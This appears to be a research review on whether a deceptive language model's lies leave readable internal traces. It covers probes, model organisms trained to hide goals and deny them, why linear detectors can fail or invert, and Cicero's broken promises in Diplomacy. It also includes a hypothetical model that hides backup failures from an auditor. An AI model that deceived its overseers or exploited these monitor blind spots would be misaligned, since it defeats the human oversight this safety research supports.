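# Does a Deceptive Language Model Have to Reason Through Identifiable Internal Regions?

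## What the claim says and how a model's internal activity is described

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further to serve as assistants. They sometimes make statements that conflict with information they demonstrably have, and many researchers expect that more capable models could deceive the people who build and use them. One way to catch this would be to examine the numbers the network computes while it produces an answer. Several hopes for doing so rest on the claim that a model cannot conceal an intention without characteristic activity in some part of the network, and that people can find this part in advance and watch it.

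In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B extra training (fine-tuning) so that it steers users who ask about graphics processors toward renting them from Bird Labs, a cloud provider the researchers invented. The model does this only when the operator's instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer, and when such a customer asks about a hidden goal, it denies having one. The paper also compares two fine-tuned models that deny the same goal, only one of which has it. Once the researchers remove the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, the two transcripts have the same structure, and a reader cannot tell which denial is the lie.

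An observer with access to the network's internal numbers faces three separate requirements. First, the observer must find a difference between the two denials that exists because one of them is false. Second, for the difference to be useful, it must also appear in denials the observer has not yet labelled. Third, to be confident that no lie goes undetected, the observer needs a reason to think that every lie must show this difference.

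Researchers call models with a deliberately implanted flaw *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. They fine-tuned each model either on 3,000 chats that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. At first, the models often confessed when asked. The researchers therefore used an automated system to elicit confessions, rewrote them as answers that revealed nothing, and trained the models on those answers. Confessions then became much rarer. The early confessions are decent evidence that the models knew something about their own behaviour. It is less clear whether the later denials are lies or rote responses. The model organisms in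 *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) provide better evidence of lying, because they discuss the hidden behaviour openly in their written reasoning and then deny it in the answer.

Researchers have named deception as a main reason to study the insides of neural networks since at least 2016. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) list examples by Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Evan Hubinger and others in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The argument for an internal detector is that a model that can plan, and can tell when people are testing it, may behave well only during tests. Purely behavioural tests could then become unreliable, as Angelou and Smith (2025) say in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to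 deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Reading the model's written reasoning helps for now, but future models may not write their deception down.

The AuditBench results suggest the opposite. An automated investigator found the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs with its best tool, which only prompted the model and examined its replies, and in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. Tools that used the network's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. But some of AuditBench's 56 models displayed their hidden behaviour in everyday replies, which a careful deceiver would avoid.

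### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token. The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

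Each layer keeps the vector it receives and adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes as a single vector that evolves from layer to layer. Two kinds of parts do most of the adding. *Attention heads* move information between positions. In a text that begins "The bridge we crossed yesterday was", a head at work on "was" can bring over information from "bridge". *Neurons* work on one position at a time. Each computes a single number from the vector there, and this number, as *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out, multiplies a fixed vector that belongs to the neuron. The product goes into the residual stream. If *h* is the vector before the layer, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on are the outputs of the heads, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the activations of the neurons, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on their fixed vectors, then the vector after the layer is

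*h* + (*o*₁ + *o*₂ + …) + (*a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …).

Because the outputs of a model's components are added together, an experimenter can subtract one head's contribution and leave the others in place. Later layers receive only the total, so if two heads can make the same contribution, which one makes it has no effect on those layers.

The *components* of a network are its neurons, attention heads and layers, and most of them do more than one job. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, conclude that networks do not divide naturally into these components, because a single neuron or head tends to respond to several unrelated things. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) agrees about neurons but holds that attention can usually be interpreted directly.

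The properties a network represents seem to match *directions* better than individual neurons. The numbers in a vector are the coordinates of a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. How far the point lies along the line can indicate how strongly some property is present. A property that activations represent, often in this way, is called a *feature*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Networks also appear to use *superposition*,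 storing more features than they have dimensions in overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once.

"Region" can therefore mean two things. It can mean a limited set of components, such as five heads in one layer, much like a region on a map of the brain. Or it can mean a limited *subspace*, which is one direction or a few taken together. A direction has a coefficient for each coordinate, and usually few of the coefficients are zero. A direction in the activations of one layer's neurons may thus involve every neuron in the layer slightly, while the same neurons take part in many other directions. Such a region is a tiny share of the space. Someone who found a "lying" direction of this kind could measure it and even erase it, but couldn't trace it to a small group of neurons.

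Researchers usually find a direction with a *probe*, a classifier trained on activations. They collect activations from examples labeled honest or deceptive. A linear probe learns one weight for each coordinate, so that the sum *w*·*h* + *b* is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones, and the weights *w* define a direction. The common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 0.995 for the two identical denials, but their probe is itself a small transformer that takes in six layers at once, so the result does not show where in the model the difference lies. A probe also shows only a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that activations can carry information about a concept without the network ever using that information.

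To learn whether a network uses the information found in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the output changes. *Ablation* removes a component's activation or erases a direction. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and patch in one component's activation from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. Similarly, patching between a lie and an honest answer doesn't detect machinery that both use.

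A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carry out a behaviour. Researchers find one by choosing a task, patching the parts of the network in turn, and keeping those that affect the model's performance on it. Circuits tend to describe average behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits approximated a network well across a set of examples but poorly on individual ones, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect a particular lie.

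### Knowing falsehoods and levels of deception

The Bird Labs denial may be a *knowing falsehood*, a term Hollinsworth and colleagues define formally. Let *r* be the model's final response and *C* the context that precedes it. Then *r* contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement *s* that the model, given *C*, believes to be false, whether or not *s* is actually false. For example, a model that wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia and answered "Canberra" would be telling a knowing falsehood.

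Belief is the difficult part, and the definition accepts three kinds of evidence for it. The context may plainly contain the fact, as when a tool has just returned it. The model may reliably give the true answer once the experimenters remove the pressure that pushed it toward the false one. Or the model may have done well in training where doing well required learning the fact. Hidden-goal models depend on this third kind of evidence, which a transcript does not contain.

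Smith and colleagues define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome. This overlaps with knowingly saying false things, but the two are not the same. An actor says false things on stage without deceiving anyone, and a car dealer can deceive a buyer by mentioning only the flattering facts. Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of falsehoods could still catch strategic deceivers, because people can question the model afterwards and run the detector on its replies. This should work if the model answers with plain assertions, but the detector would miss a model that keeps saying misleading but true things.

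Deceptive behaviour also varies in how much calculation it involves. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of animal deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986.

*Passive* deception comes from a lasting trait that the deceiver cannot turn off. A stick insect, for example, looks like a twig whether or not a bird is near. The AI counterpart is an image generator trained until a second network can no longer distinguish its pictures from real ones.

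*Conditioned* deception responds to circumstances, but an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain it. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining gets it let out. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably giving a trained response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. The original scale separates innate from learned behaviour here, but Smith and colleagues merge the two because the distinction has no obvious meaning for a language model.

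Deception is *tactical* when the deceiver does it because of the effect it will have on another's state of mind. Biologists have described it in primates and in corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens. A model would be deceiving tactically if it underperformed on a test because it had reasoned that a poor score made its release more likely.

We can tell habit from tactics by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs. The Bird Labs model learned to deny through training, but that doesn't show whether its denials are tactics or a habit like the dog's whining. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about fine-tuned models in general, because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes.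 They also expect, by default, that the lower levels of deception use separate, purpose-built mechanisms. If they are right, a detector's good performance on trained reflexes may be little evidence that it will work on a model that plans.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim about characteristic activity comes in three strengths, and discussions slide easily from one to another.

On the *trace* reading, a model's internal activity when it lies differs in some way from its activity when it is honest. This claim is nearly trivial unless the difference correlates with lying rather than with the prompt's wording, because any two different prompts produce different activations. Two runs of the same model would refute the claim if one ended in a knowing falsehood and the other in an honest answer, but their activations were identical at every layer and position up to the reply. Both runs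 must come from the same model because models with different weights can produce different activations for reasons unrelated to lying.

On the *signature* reading, the same readable difference recurs across cases, so a detector fitted to some lies also works on lies of other kinds. The failure of one probe does not refute this, because a better probe might have succeeded. Stronger evidence against it would be finding a class of lies on which detectors fitted to other lies persistently do no better than chance, while a detector fitted to that class does well. Lies in that class would then leave traces, but these would have nothing in common with the traces of other lies. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that only looks up stored answers in a huge table. Some of the answers might count as lies, and each would have its own address, but the addresses would contain no pattern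 that could predict the next lie.

On the *region* reading, the reasoning behind a deception must pass through a part of the network that people can identify in advance. If so, removing that part should leave the model unable to deceive. A counterexample would be a model that lies as well as before after researchers ablate the region they had named, perhaps because another route can produce the same lie. Strictly, this result would rule out only that region, and a defender could always propose another. But if every new kind of lie requires a new region, found after the fact, then the regions are not being identified in advance, as this reading requires.

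Deception can have a signature in a model's activations without depending on a particular region. Interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because liars are more likely to be stressed, but Smith and colleagues observe that people can lie without being stressed. Similarly, a difference in a network's activations could be a by-product of deception, in which case a model that lost it would still deceive. The word "cannot" in the claim therefore depends on reading it as a claim about regions.

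Few researchers assert that models contain a literal deception module. Smith and colleagues mention a "deception" feature that must activate with every lie, but only as the easiest imaginable case for a detector, and they warn that such shared machinery may not exist. More often the premise is implicit, as Angelou and Smith find in much of the work with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. Researchers doing this work tend to expect a feature, or a set of features, for each belief or intention, though intentions and mechanisms could be related in other ways. People who build monitors can often rely on a weaker premise. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a method that flags both the causes of deception and the mere recognition of deceptive behaviour would still help to catch the causes. Such a monitor needs only a signature, but a developer who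 wants to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a model is honest also needs the region reading to be true.

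## Why a lie that depends on the truth leaves some internal trace

Suppose a company uses a model to run its nightly backups, and the model has learned to hide failures from the auditor. Denying every failure would not work for long, because the auditor sometimes reads the error log herself. To hide failures well, the model has to work out whether the backup failed and whether the auditor has read the log. It also needs an explanation that fits what she already knows, such as a slow connection. And each time a backup fails, it has to decide whether to tell her or hide it.

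The best argument that such a model must give itself away internally generalizes from cases like this one:

1. A model that deceives flexibly adjusts its answers to the facts and to the listener.
2. It can do so only if something in its computation varies with the facts, with the listener's beliefs, with the false story, and with the choice between telling and hiding.
3. Whatever in the prompt shapes the answer does so by way of the activations.
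4. So all four are in the activations while the model lies.
5. So an observer who can see the activations can read them there.

In a forum discussion of Cicero, an AI system that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, one commenter combined the last two steps, arguing that a deceptive agent's plans and its picture of the world "must all be in there somewhere, and therefore be interpretable". Step 5 does not follow from the first four steps. Those steps hold up fairly well for a model like the backup manager, though the "choice" in step 2 is less certain than the rest.

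There is some direct evidence that models represent a listener's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) fitted probes to the attention heads of two models, one of them Mistral-7B, and predicted from the activations both what a story's protagonist believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. The performance of linear probes varied with the model and the task, and was better for the observer's belief than for the protagonist's. Nonlinear probes did better overall. A character in a story is not the user, but a model that can track a character's false belief has part of what it would need to exploit a user's false belief.

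### What the answer guarantees about the activations

Step 4 has an exact version. Let *T* be the fact in question, *X* the prompt, *Z* the complete activations of one layer, at every token position, and *Y* a one-word answer. The prompt determines *Z*, and the later layers compute the answer from *Z* alone. The fact can therefore reach the answer only along the chain

*T* → *X* → *Z* → *Y*.

For any such chain, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

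*I*(*T*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *X*).

Here *I*(*T*; *Y*), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the fact. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use the theorem to study probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, and summarize it as saying that processing can only lose information. Randomly choosing a token at the end can make the answer less informative about the fact, but not more. The word "complete" matters because the inequality doesn't guarantee that a single neuron, or the vector at one position, carries information about the fact. A later attention head can still bring that information in from elsewhere.

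Take a fact that is true or false with equal probability, so that an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty, and a model that always asserts the opposite. Anyone who knows the model's habit can recover the fact from the answer, so no uncertainty remains:

*I*(*T*; *Y*) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If a model lies with perfect consistency, its answers are as informative about the truth as an honest model's. In both cases, the full bit must pass through every layer's complete activations on its way from the prompt to the answer.

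When a model lies only to some people, the inequality has to be applied separately to each group of conversations. Suppose the model lies to the auditor, tells the truth to an engineer, and talks to each equally often. Someone who pools all the answers without knowing who asked learns nothing about the fact, because a "yes" is as often false as true. But the answers given to the auditor carry one bit about the fact, and so do the answers given to the engineer. The activations must therefore carry the fact in both groups.

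If a model says "no" whatever the facts are, its answer carries zero bits about them, so the inequality no longer guarantees that its activations carry any. The model still says something false every time the right answer is "yes". Whether it is lying in those cases depends on whether it represents the fact at all, and its answers alone can't show that. The AuditBench models, which were trained to deny their hidden behaviors, may be close to this case. A model's hidden goal is also the same in every conversation, so the fact doesn't vary within one model, and nothing in the model can carry information about it in this sense. Comparing a true denial of a goal with a false one can therefore require two models.

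The argument therefore covers lies that depend on the truth, meaning the model would have said something different if the fact had been different. A flexible deceiver tells many such lies, but a model that deceives by trained reflex may tell none.

### How little it takes to be "in there"

The constant denier's activations may well contain the fact anyway, for a reason unrelated to lying. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. Their proof treats the distance between the two activation vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with measure zero. For any two prompts, the researchers can construct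 a setting of the weights that gives them different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialization therefore has probability zero of landing in that set, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token activations in any model or layer they checked. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without any wrong tokens. They conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

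So if the backup log is in the prompt, the outcome of the backup is in the activations, even in a model that ignores the log completely. This makes step 4 easy to establish, but it also makes step 4 very weak evidence that the model knows anything. Pimentel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about grammar. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, an earlier language model, so the activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Searching the activations to find out whether they contain the grammar would be pointless, because the answer is already known. By the same reasoning, a given model's activations can't contain more information about whether it is about to lie than the prompt does. An observer with the weights and unlimited computing power could work out from the prompt whether the model is about to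 lie.

People look at activations all the same, because the network has already done some of the work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a definition. Let *V* be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, for instance all linear probes. The *V*-information that the activations provide about the fact is

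*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *T*) = *H*ᵥ(*T*) − *H*ᵥ(*T* | *Z*).

The last term is the lowest average surprise that any rule in *V* can achieve given *Z*, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule assigns to the right answer. *H*ᵥ(*T*) is the same quantity without *Z*. The result is ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, but it can be far smaller if *V* contains only simple ones.

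Intercepted messages in a strong cipher, for example, have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but almost no usable information for anyone who lacks the key. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Neural networks do something similar when they turn raw input into features. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), learned representations cannot hold more Shannon information about a label than the input does, but they can hold more usable information.

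The forum argument fails at the step from "must all be in there somewhere" to "therefore be interpretable." The first phrase is a claim about mutual information, and it is correct for lies that depend on the truth. The second is a claim about usable information, and no theorem derives it from the first. Whether the network's computation makes the lie easy to read depends on what was useful for it to compute.

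### A lie that no linear probe can separate

The gap can arise from mechanisms much simpler than encryption. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The number *B* is +1 if the model believes the answer to a question is yes, and −1 if it believes the answer is no. The number *A* is +1 if the model is about to say yes, and −1 if it is about to say no. The model is lying when *A* and *B* differ.

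| Belief *B* | Assertion *A* | Product *BA* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | honest "yes" |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | honest "no" |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | false denial |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | false affirmation |

With belief on the horizontal axis and assertion on the vertical axis, the four cases are the corners of a square. The honest answers are at the top right and bottom left, and the lies are at the other two corners. No straight line separates the lies from the honest answers. The center of the square is halfway between the two lies and also halfway between the two honest answers, so it would have to be on both sides of such a line.

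At best, a line can cut off one corner, which classifies three of the four cases correctly. Such a linear probe might catch every false denial but miss every false affirmation. Its accuracy of 75% also overstates how well it separates lies from honest answers. If the four cases are equally common, any weighted sum of *B* and *A* has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the scores for lies and for honest answers are both symmetric around zero. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the activations hold one bit about whether the model is lying, and linear probes can use none of it, even though multiplying *B* by *A* identifies every lie.

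This model has no deception variable. *B* is an ordinary belief that the model would also use to answer honestly, and *A* is an ordinary plan to say a word. It is easy to imagine how such a model could arise. A flatterer, for example, sets *A* to whatever the user hopes to hear, without using *B*. It tells a knowing falsehood whenever the user's wish conflicts with *B*, but it never chooses between telling the truth and hiding it. That choice was the part of step 2 that looked least secure.

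Something resembling the two numbers appears in a model told to lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) gave a Llama model true-or-false questions under an honest prompt and a lying prompt, and fitted probes for the truth to the attention heads under each. In the early-middle layers, a fair number of probes carried over from one prompt to the other, with accuracy reaching about 90%. In later layers, the two sets of probes pointed in opposite directions. A natural reading is that the earlier layers represent what is true, much like *B*, and the later ones what the model is going to say, much like *A*, which is the reverse of the truth when the model lies. The probes alone can't confirm this.

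The situation changes if the network computes the mismatch itself, which takes only two neurons. One outputs *B* − *A* when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is active only for false denials. The other does the same with *A* − *B*, so it is active only for false affirmations. If both write the same vector into the residual stream, every lie adds twice that vector and every honest answer adds nothing. A linear probe along that vector then separates lies from honest answers perfectly, and the information usable by linear probes rises from zero bits to one, although the total information stays the same.

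A model might have good reasons to compute this mismatch. The backup manager has to remember which of its statements were false to keep its story consistent next week. The flatterer has no such need, but models may compute mismatches even when they have no use for them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) tests Rohin Shah's claim that when a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents whether exactly one of them is present (their XOR, which is the mismatch in our example), even when it has no obvious reason to. The experiments were meant to refute the claim, which had seemed absurd, but they showed that Shah was right.

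It is less clear how far this holds. In the comments under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, someone who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% accuracy for the two separate features but no more than 75% for their XOR. A probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the XOR. Another commenter suggested that XORs arise by interference. If the network computes *B* slightly differently depending on whether *A* is present, a probe can detect the combination from that difference. A monitor could use even this by-product if the margin were large enough.

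### Readable, recurring and local

For lies that depend on the truth, the argument from required computation supports the trace reading. It does not support the signature or region readings, because a trace can exist without being linearly readable, be linearly readable without recurring, and recur without being local. In the square of beliefs and assertions, for example, a trace exists but no linear probe can read it.

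A lie can leave a readable trace that differs from one kind of lie to another. A network could represent the mismatch between the truth and its answer along one vector when it lies about backups and along an unrelated vector when it lies about medicine. A probe trained on one kind of lie would then fail on the other. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar pattern in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They tested probes on four sets of lies, which ranged from false claims about being human to denials of hazardous knowledge. After each answer they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as the reply, and took the activations at that point. Probes trained on half of a set and tested on the other half averaged an AUROC of 0.93. A probe trained on different lies and applied at the same point averaged 0.41. The 0.93 may partly reflect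 other differences between lies and honest answers within a set, so it is stronger evidence that the probes detected some difference than that they detected deception.

In the square, a linear probe can also do worse than guessing. If the only lies in its training data are false affirmations, it will learn to score *A* − *B*, which separates that data perfectly. On false denials, it gives each lie a lower score than any honest answer, for an AUROC of zero, although the model represents beliefs and assertions exactly as before. In the test where the model denied hazardous knowledge it had, the ordinary linear probe of Moustafa and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.14 at a shallow layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. They infer that the internal representation of a direct fabrication is inverted relative to that of a false denial under safety pressure, and add that the difference between their synthetic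 training data and the test prompts probably contributed. The toy example suggests that the score can reverse without the representation of deception reversing, though nobody has shown that this happened in their model.

If real lies looked like the square, we might expect quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of coordinates, to beat linear ones. The quadratic probes averaged 0.42, against 0.47 for the ordinary linear probe. This is weaker evidence against the square than it seems, because the quadratic probes also had to generalize from other kinds of lies, and a product learned on one kind may be wrong for another. A fairer test would fit both kinds of probe within a single set.

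Mismatch features that arise by accident make recurrence even harder. Someone who trains a probe only on statements about geography can't tell a direction for "false" from a direction for "false XOR about geography", since the two differ only by a sign on that data. The probe may use a mixture of both, and the XOR part will reverse sign on every other subject. One worry raised in the XOR post was that finding a good direction would therefore require training data that varies in every feature the model represents. A commenter replied that basic features are usually more prominent in the activations than their combinations, so a probe will tend to find the basic one. That seems right, and it would explain why probes ever work on new data, but it helps only if deception is one of the basic features.

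Finally, a trace can recur in every lie without being local. Hundreds of attention heads might each contribute a small share of it, or many directions might carry copies. Moustafa and colleagues repeatedly fitted a linear classifier and erased the direction it used. In the test where the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, the ordinary probe scored 0.84 at the deeper layer, and the version with directions erased still scored 0.82. If one direction had carried the whole signal, erasing it should have lowered the score to about 0.5. A trace can also, in principle, be local without recurring in every lie. A monitor that watched the neuron that is active only for false denials would miss every false affirmation.

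## Whether an intention has to correspond to any one internal part

In the square of beliefs and assertions, we assumed that the number *B* stood for what the model believed. Real networks have no number labeled "belief", and they may contain nothing that deserves the label. Angelou and Smith raise this problem in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. Someone who says that a model is deceiving a user gives an *intentional* description, which attributes mental states such as beliefs and desires to the model. Researchers who study the insides of networks instead give *algorithmic* descriptions, which use circuits, directions and features to explain how the network carries out a task.

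An intentional state need not match any single part of the description of a model's algorithm. Angelou and Smith therefore expect that researchers could learn much more about circuits and features and still be unable to use that knowledge to build a reliable deception detector. Their objection applies mainly to detectors derived from an understanding of how deception works. It applies less to a probe fitted to labeled examples, which needs a recurring pattern but not a theory of intentions.

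### Four ways an intention could relate to a mechanism

In the most convenient case, one variable in the network corresponds to the intention. Angelou and Smith give the example of the "refusal direction", a direction in activation space that reliably triggers a model to turn down a request. An observer could report a measurement along this direction instead of saying that the model has decided to refuse. But refusing may not involve much of a decision. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in this respect, and that some seem to reason about a request while others have learned a crude trigger. If the direction only carries the output of a trigger, it is weak evidence that a plan would have a direction too.

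An intention could also be made up of simpler states, which are themselves made up of simpler ones, down to pieces that each have their own variable. The square is a small example, with two pieces combined by multiplication. If an intention had twenty pieces and a complicated rule for combining them, the people building a monitor would have to discover both the pieces and the rule.

Networks may also hold redundant versions of the same state. A model might represent a fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how the user phrases the question. An observer who had found only one version would have correctly matched an intentional state to a mechanism, but would still miss any lie that relied on the other two.

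Finally, a state can be *tacit*, meaning that it shows in how the system behaves although no part of the system corresponds to it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* uses the Game of Life as one illustration. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, but the rules do not mention gliders, and no cell is dedicated to producing them.

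The other illustration comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, departments and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way all these places are organized, and the visitor's mistake is to expect one more building. If deception is like this, a researcher who searches a network for the part that deceives is making the same mistake.

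Ryle's story shows that someone can list every part of a system and still miss something real. It doesn't show that deception is more like the University than like the library. The gliders also suggest that tacit things can be easy to detect. A short program can find gliders anywhere on a grid by looking for their few characteristic shapes, so they have a signature even though no fixed set of cells produces them. Angelou and Smith accept that such useful higher-level patterns may exist. They worry more about systems so irreducible that nobody can predict them without running them in full, and they admit they don't know what their research program would be if deception worked that way.

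### The lookup table and the chess program

Smith and colleagues imagine a feature that activates with every lie, which would be the easiest case for a detector. Because they stipulate the feature, the example shows only what would be sufficient for detection. The feature would not have to be specific to lying, since a monitor could also use one that was active for any false statement, no matter who made it.

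The lookup table is at the other extreme, because its stored lies have no pattern in common. It is based on a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. A monitor that knows the right answers could still detect the lies, but it would be relying on that knowledge rather than on the table's internals. The case shows that even humanlike behavior doesn't guarantee that a system's lies have anything in common internally.

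No one could build a table that covers every possible conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Smith and colleagues make the same point about a table of GPT-3's outputs. A real network has to reuse its machinery across a vast number of inputs, so it must have some structure that its answers share. This is a good but limited reply to the lookup table, because the shared machinery might handle grammar, facts and planning without any part specific to lying. A network could also be partly like the table, with stock denials for a few topics and real computation for everything else.

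The machine in the chess case could exist. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way to open a line of attack for a piece behind it. Suppose a program plays many discovered attacks and chooses each move by tree search. It works through possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leads to the best one. An opponent can usefully expect discovered attacks from this program, but the program may contain no discovered-attack feature, because the search finds each attack separately.

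The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for beating the program, although its code contained no such statement.

The linguistic counterpart would be a model that considers several replies, predicts how the listener would react to each, and gives the one with the best predicted result. Sometimes that reply is false. The model uses the same search when it tells the truth, and it has no separate step for deciding to deceive. Ablating the search would stop the model's strategic lies, but it would also stop the model from planning honest answers.

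The chess case proves that a regular pattern in behavior doesn't require a dedicated part. An observer with access to the internals could still detect the pattern, because the program has to represent the board and the chosen move, and the observer can use both to check whether the move uncovers an attack. Similarly, an observer might check a talking model's chosen reply against the facts it used in its search. Smith and colleagues say that this exact mechanism is not very plausible for language models, although models that reason over many internal steps without writing anything down might have something like it.

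Angelou and Smith credit a version of the chess argument to an earlier essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The discussion under that essay distinguishes the claim that everything a network represents has an interpretable feature from the claim that features are directions. The first could be true even if the second is false. So failing to find a deception direction is not yet evidence that deception is tacit, since the network might represent it explicitly in a more complicated format.

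### Does a belief need an internal representation?

For Dennett, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. He calls this way of treating it the *intentional stance*, and Smith and colleagues adopt it. Any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions help to predict the third. If a dog wants food and believes that a sandwich is unattended, we can guess that it will take the sandwich. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary, so a lookup table that passed every behavioral test would have beliefs and could lie.

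This view also makes it doubtful that there is always one exact belief to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that he left it in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Many such beliefs would fit everything he says and does, and there may be no further fact about which one he holds. If a model's beliefs are like this, two researchers could disagree about which statement a feature stands for without either being wrong.

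Representational theories of belief are stricter because they require an internal structure that reflects what the agent believes, such as a sentence in an internal language of thought. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for a psychological theory to involve beliefs and desires. The theory has to posit states that can be true or false (or fulfilled or unfulfilled), that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalizations of everyday psychology, for example that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

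Fodor's theory is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find intentions inside networks. If it is right, a model that intends to deceive must contain an explicit state that helps cause the deception, and tacit intentions are impossible. But his conditions don't require the state to sit in a few components, look the same in every case, or be readable by a simple classifier, so it could be composite or redundant. Part of the theory's case also rests on how it defines intention. A model without the explicit state could mislead its users exactly as a deceiver would, but a representationalist would conclude that it wasn't really deceiving them.

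Park and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Their examples include simulated organisms that evolved to play dead during a test meant to remove the ones that reproduced fastest. Under so broad a definition, deception plainly doesn't have to involve an internal intention. The claim that it must is worth arguing about only if it is limited to systems that conceal something they intend.

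### Cicero's broken promises

It can be hard to tell whether a system belongs in that group, even when its intentions are written down. Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private before giving orders. A planning module predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's. Meta calls these planned moves *intents*, and a language model writes messages that fit them. The developers described Cicero as largely honest, and one of them, Mike Lewis, wrote that it never intentionally backstabs but sometimes changes its mind.

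Park and colleagues found a game that they think refutes this. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. They argue that a change of mind can't explain the promise, because Cicero had already planned the betrayal when it made the promise.

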